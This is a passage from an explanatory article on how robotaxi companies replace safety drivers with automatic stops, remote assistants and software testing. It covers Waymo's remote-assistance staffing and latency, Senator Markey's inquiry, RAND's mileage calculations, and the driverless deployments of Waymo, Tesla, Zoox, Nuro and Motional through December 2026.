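| Avoid a collision that the software is about to cause | Safety driver | Nobody; the software has to avoid causing it |
| Take control when the car detects a fault | Safety driver | Backup systems and an automatic stop |
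| Get past a confusing obstruction | Safety driver | The car, sometimes with advice from a remote assistant |
| Move a car that can't continue | Safety driver | A roadside crew, or occasionally a police officer |
| Record problems | Software operator | Automatic logs and records of remote assistance |
| Repair the software | Engineers at the office | Engineers at the office |

The automatic stop replaces the driver only when the car detects that something is wrong. Google's first report to California listed 272 failures that the cars had detected themselves. A driverless car can respond to many such failures by switching to backup equipment and pulling over, and Mahan's car already had backup computers. It can also pull over if it loses contact with the people supporting it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that a driverless Aurora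 truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered its request.

In the other 69 cases in Google's report, including all 13 simulated contacts, the driver noticed the problem. The car can't replace this part of the driver's job by pulling over, because it won't pull over for a mistake it hasn't detected. A company can responsibly remove the driver only once such errors are rare enough to accept.

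Stopping can be dangerous too, for instance in a lane of a fast road. Waymo has built a tool for such cases that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

### What a remote assistant can do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives an example much like the cones on West Middlefield Road. If a construction site has an unusual arrangement of cones, the car may send a remote assistant a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The assistant can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and see a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected.

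Usually, assistants just answer a question from the car. They can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path. On one blocked, narrow street, an assistant guided a car to make room for a truck by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid. The car continues to steer and brake, and it can reject a suggestion or delay following it. In another Waymo example, the car waited before following a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

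As with Torcellini's takeover, the assistant's answer leaves the software unchanged, so another car that meets the same cones may have to ask again.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half were in the United States and half in the Philippines. Assistants answer one request at a time, usually within seconds, rather than each watching a group of cars, and the next request may come from a different city. More senior staff, all in the United States, handle collisions and talk to the police.

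Tesla wrote in its reply to Markey that its remote staff could drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 miles per hour. Aurora, Waymo and Zoox told him that their remote staff don't drive the vehicles.

### How often the cars need help

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the number of requests would be of little use because its cars resolve the vast majority before an assistant answers. That is a fair objection to publishing only that number, but Markey had also asked how often human input changed a car's plan, and Waymo treated that as a trade secret.

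Waymo's staffing gives only a rough idea of how often its cars need help. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drives. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, they answer about one request every 6 miles if they are busy half the time, or one every 57 miles if they are busy 5% of the time. The staffing figure fits both rates, but the cars would be much more self-sufficient in the second case.

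A former Waymo remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. In a letter to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey contrasted this with the 21 disengagements Waymo had reported for more than 600,000 miles in 2020, and called the discrepancy unexplained. The two figures probably measure different things, since answering a car's query about cones wouldn't normally have counted as a disengagement under California's rule. Still, the operator's account is a good reason to want figures on remote interventions as well, since a company could report very few disengagements even if its cars needed remote help all day.

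Remote assistants can also make things worse, as a safety driver's takeover did in the 2018 motorcycle collision. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told Markey that its cars could reject suggestions, but this one didn't. The software can reject bad advice only if it detects what makes the advice wrong.

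During a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to move a Waymo car out of the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he took about 30 seconds to get in, then nearly a minute to switch off self-driving and drive to a parking garage while in contact with Waymo. The episode lasted under three minutes, which is quick for someone unfamiliar with the car, but a safety driver could have started moving it at once. Waymo says its own roadside staff will reach a stopped car within a few minutes and drive the passenger onward.

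### Why remote staff can't make emergency takeovers

Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. If an assistant abroad could brake the car, the picture would take a quarter of a second to reach them and the command another quarter of a second to get back. At 44 miles per hour, the speed of Uber's car in Tempe, a car travels about 10 metres in that half-second.

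That delay would matter, but the bigger problem is that the assistant isn't watching when the emergency begins. The car has to request help, the system has to find someone free, and that person has to work out what is happening on a street they may never have seen. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". In Tempe, Uber's software didn't predict a collision until the last second and a half, so any request for help would have come too late.

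Markey's office also worries that, because of delay, a remote assistant may see an outdated picture and give dangerous advice. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no federal standard limits delay in remote assistance. The difference between 150 and 250 milliseconds probably matters little when an assistant is deciding which lane some cones close, because the cones aren't moving. It matters more when the answer depends on traffic, and the car then has to check the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment.

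Remote driving provides some evidence on whether a person in an office could do the safety driver's job. Unlike remote assistants, remote drivers drive the car continuously, from a desk with screens, a steering wheel and pedals. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 people learning to do this in Las Vegas for Vay Technology, where Hans works. Over 14,292 kilometres, a safety driver in the car had to correct the trainees' mistakes 183 times, or about once every 78 kilometres.

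About 38% of these interventions were for failing to respond in time to other road users or obstacles. Another 22% were for leaving the lane, mostly to the left, and 19% for braking too late for a sign or traffic light. Most of the beginners who braked too late had seen the sign or light and called it out, but hadn't braked hard enough. In a companion study of the same interventions, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) point to the delay and the limited physical feedback from the car as problems for remote drivers' control.

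The trainees made most of their gains in their first 400 kilometres. The safety driver had to step in for the most common kind of late braking once every 165 kilometres with beginners, but only once every 1,270 kilometres with trainees who had more than 200 kilometres of experience.

The study can't show how often remote assistants make mistakes, or how many of the 183 situations would have ended in a crash. It also left out interventions caused by technical failures or other people's bad driving. But conditions were fairly easy, with dry roads, daylight and speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and the remote drivers were already watching the road when each problem began. An assistant who had to take over during an emergency would be in a much worse position.

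### Approving new software

Engineers still fix the software at the office, as they did when they rode in the cars, but each release now has to be good enough to run without a safety driver to catch its mistakes.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo approves a new stage of operation. The company tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and then holds a readiness review before giving approval. Afterward, it monitors whether the cars meet the measures it used to make the decision.

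One of Waymo's methods is to have another road user do something surprising and check whether the software avoids the collision or at least makes it less severe. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo used such tests before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. These tests are well suited to the emergencies in which a safety driver might once have taken over. But engineers still have to think of the surprise or find it in their data, and nobody seems to have anticipated that the bus driver on El Camino Real wouldn't yield.

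Waymo also told Markey that it tests, in every software release cycle, whether its cars refuse unsafe paths suggested by remote assistants. The school bus incident shows that these tests can miss cases, perhaps because the car could follow the suggested path without hitting anything and still break the law.

Approving a release matters more as the fleet grows, because any new fault reaches every car. If a release introduced an error that occurred once in 100,000 miles, Waymo's fleet would make it about 40 times a week. Monitoring would probably reveal it quickly, but other road users would already have been exposed to it. Safety drivers can still find some of these faults first, and Waymo continues to employ professional drivers to validate its technology.

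### What 270 million miles can show

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, assumed that the cars had no fatal failures at all during the test. If *R* is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure and *C* is the desired level of confidence, the required distance in miles is

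*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

With 95% confidence and *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109, this gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish that the cars were safe by test driving alone before selling them.

Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026, according to the industry newsletter Understanding Robots. That total is almost equal to RAND's figure, but this doesn't mean Waymo has nearly passed RAND's test.

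The distance RAND calculated is enough only if nobody dies along the way. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and more deaths would increase the required mileage further. The benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so it would include a death caused by someone who crashed into a Waymo car.

The benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles, lorries and rural highways at night. Waymo drives only in cities it has chosen, where human drivers may have a different death rate. The calculation also assumes a constant risk per mile, but Waymo accumulated its miles over several years and many software releases, and the latest release has driven only a fraction of the 270 million. If newer releases are safer, the cars are now safer than the total suggests. But if one of them introduced a rare and deadly fault, it would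 be hard to detect in a total made up mostly of older miles.

Showing that a fleet is no worse than human drivers is easier than measuring how safe it is. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet about as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. At four million miles a week, that would take Waymo about 42 years.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so companies can measure them sooner. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without one would be enough for the basic test. Waymo reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The company made this comparison itself, and the result depends on how it estimated the human rate. But a difference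 that large over that distance is unlikely to be luck, and the local comparison avoids one of the main problems with RAND's national average. Waymo's result is much better evidence on injuries than the 270 million miles are on deaths.

PhillyVoice reports that recent findings by the nonprofit Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also support the view that self-driving cars can improve safety, though the research is still limited and lacks common standards. It also cites a Los Angeles Times report that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County have risen every year. Waymo has put more cars on the road there each year, so crashes could rise even if each car became safer. A useful comparison would need to account for miles driven and crash severity.

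Jim Harrity, a member of Philadelphia's city council, asked to see total accidents in the places where Waymo operates with and without safety drivers. Publishing these totals would be useful, but they wouldn't directly show what the drivers contribute, because Waymo removes drivers where it thinks the cars are ready. The places that still have drivers are therefore likely to be those where the software needs more improvement.

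### Who still needs a driver in December 2026

Waymo now operates about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities. It opened driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and later began paid rides in Las Vegas. In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). It still uses specialist drivers in new places, including Germany, where it announced tests in August (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

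On 2 December, Hyundai-backed Motional began carrying passengers in Las Vegas without safety drivers. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports that the cars had carried passengers with a person at the wheel since March. They serve only the downtown district, certain pick-up points on the Strip, and some popular shopping and entertainment areas. Customers book them through Uber, which now invests in such partnerships instead of building its own self-driving cars.

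Nuro announced on 24 November that it had begun tests without a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026), employees will be the first passengers, the public should follow in early 2027, and Nuro's tests in Houston have had operators at the wheel. Nine months earlier, Consumer Watchdog had cited Nuro's disengagement rate as a warning about its robotaxis. Removing the driver shows that Nuro is confident, but outsiders can't judge from it whether the warning was justified.

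Zoox's vehicles in Las Vegas have no steering wheel or pedals, and they carry passengers only between fixed destinations such as hotels and the airport. In October, visitors to San Francisco who weren't on Zoox's invitation list could ride from one shopfront to about a dozen places. Understanding Robots describes its author's nearly faultless ride there but gives it little weight because Zoox might have picked easy routes. The same caution applies to Mahan's ride.

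Tesla told Markey that it had operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. But it didn't run cars there without anyone supervising from inside until January 2026, and then only a handful. The rest had a monitor in the passenger seat, with no pedals or wheel in front of them, who couldn't steer around cones as Torcellini did. Monitors could presumably tell the car to stop, or reach across for the wheel, but Tesla's reply to Markey covers only its remote staff, not the monitors' controls.

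Tesla had about 25 driverless cars in Texas by April. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision. By October, Tesla had registered 578 vehicles for the service in Texas, including 158 Cybercabs. Cybercabs have no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla can't use an ordinary safety driver in them. It isn't known how many of the other vehicles ran without a monitor, and there isn't yet good data on how safe the driverless cars are.

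In California, Tesla's service covers a large area from San Jose to Berkeley, but every car has a safety driver behind the wheel, as the state has required so far. A smooth ride is therefore weak evidence of how the car would perform alone, since the driver may be the reason nothing went wrong on the previous thousand rides.

In March, New York City declined to renew Waymo's testing permits after opposition from the taxi lobby and concerns about safety in dense traffic. In Philadelphia, where Waymo has tested since July 2025, its cars must still have a specialist behind the wheel. In September, a woman photographed a Waymo car at a junction there that seemed to have nobody in the front, and the state's transport department told the company to investigate. Waymo checked about two dozen instances of its cars near the junction and said that each had a driver, but that tinted windows and the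 light may have hidden them. Once the state certifies it, Waymo will next move the specialist to the back seat, as it did in Chandler nine years ago.
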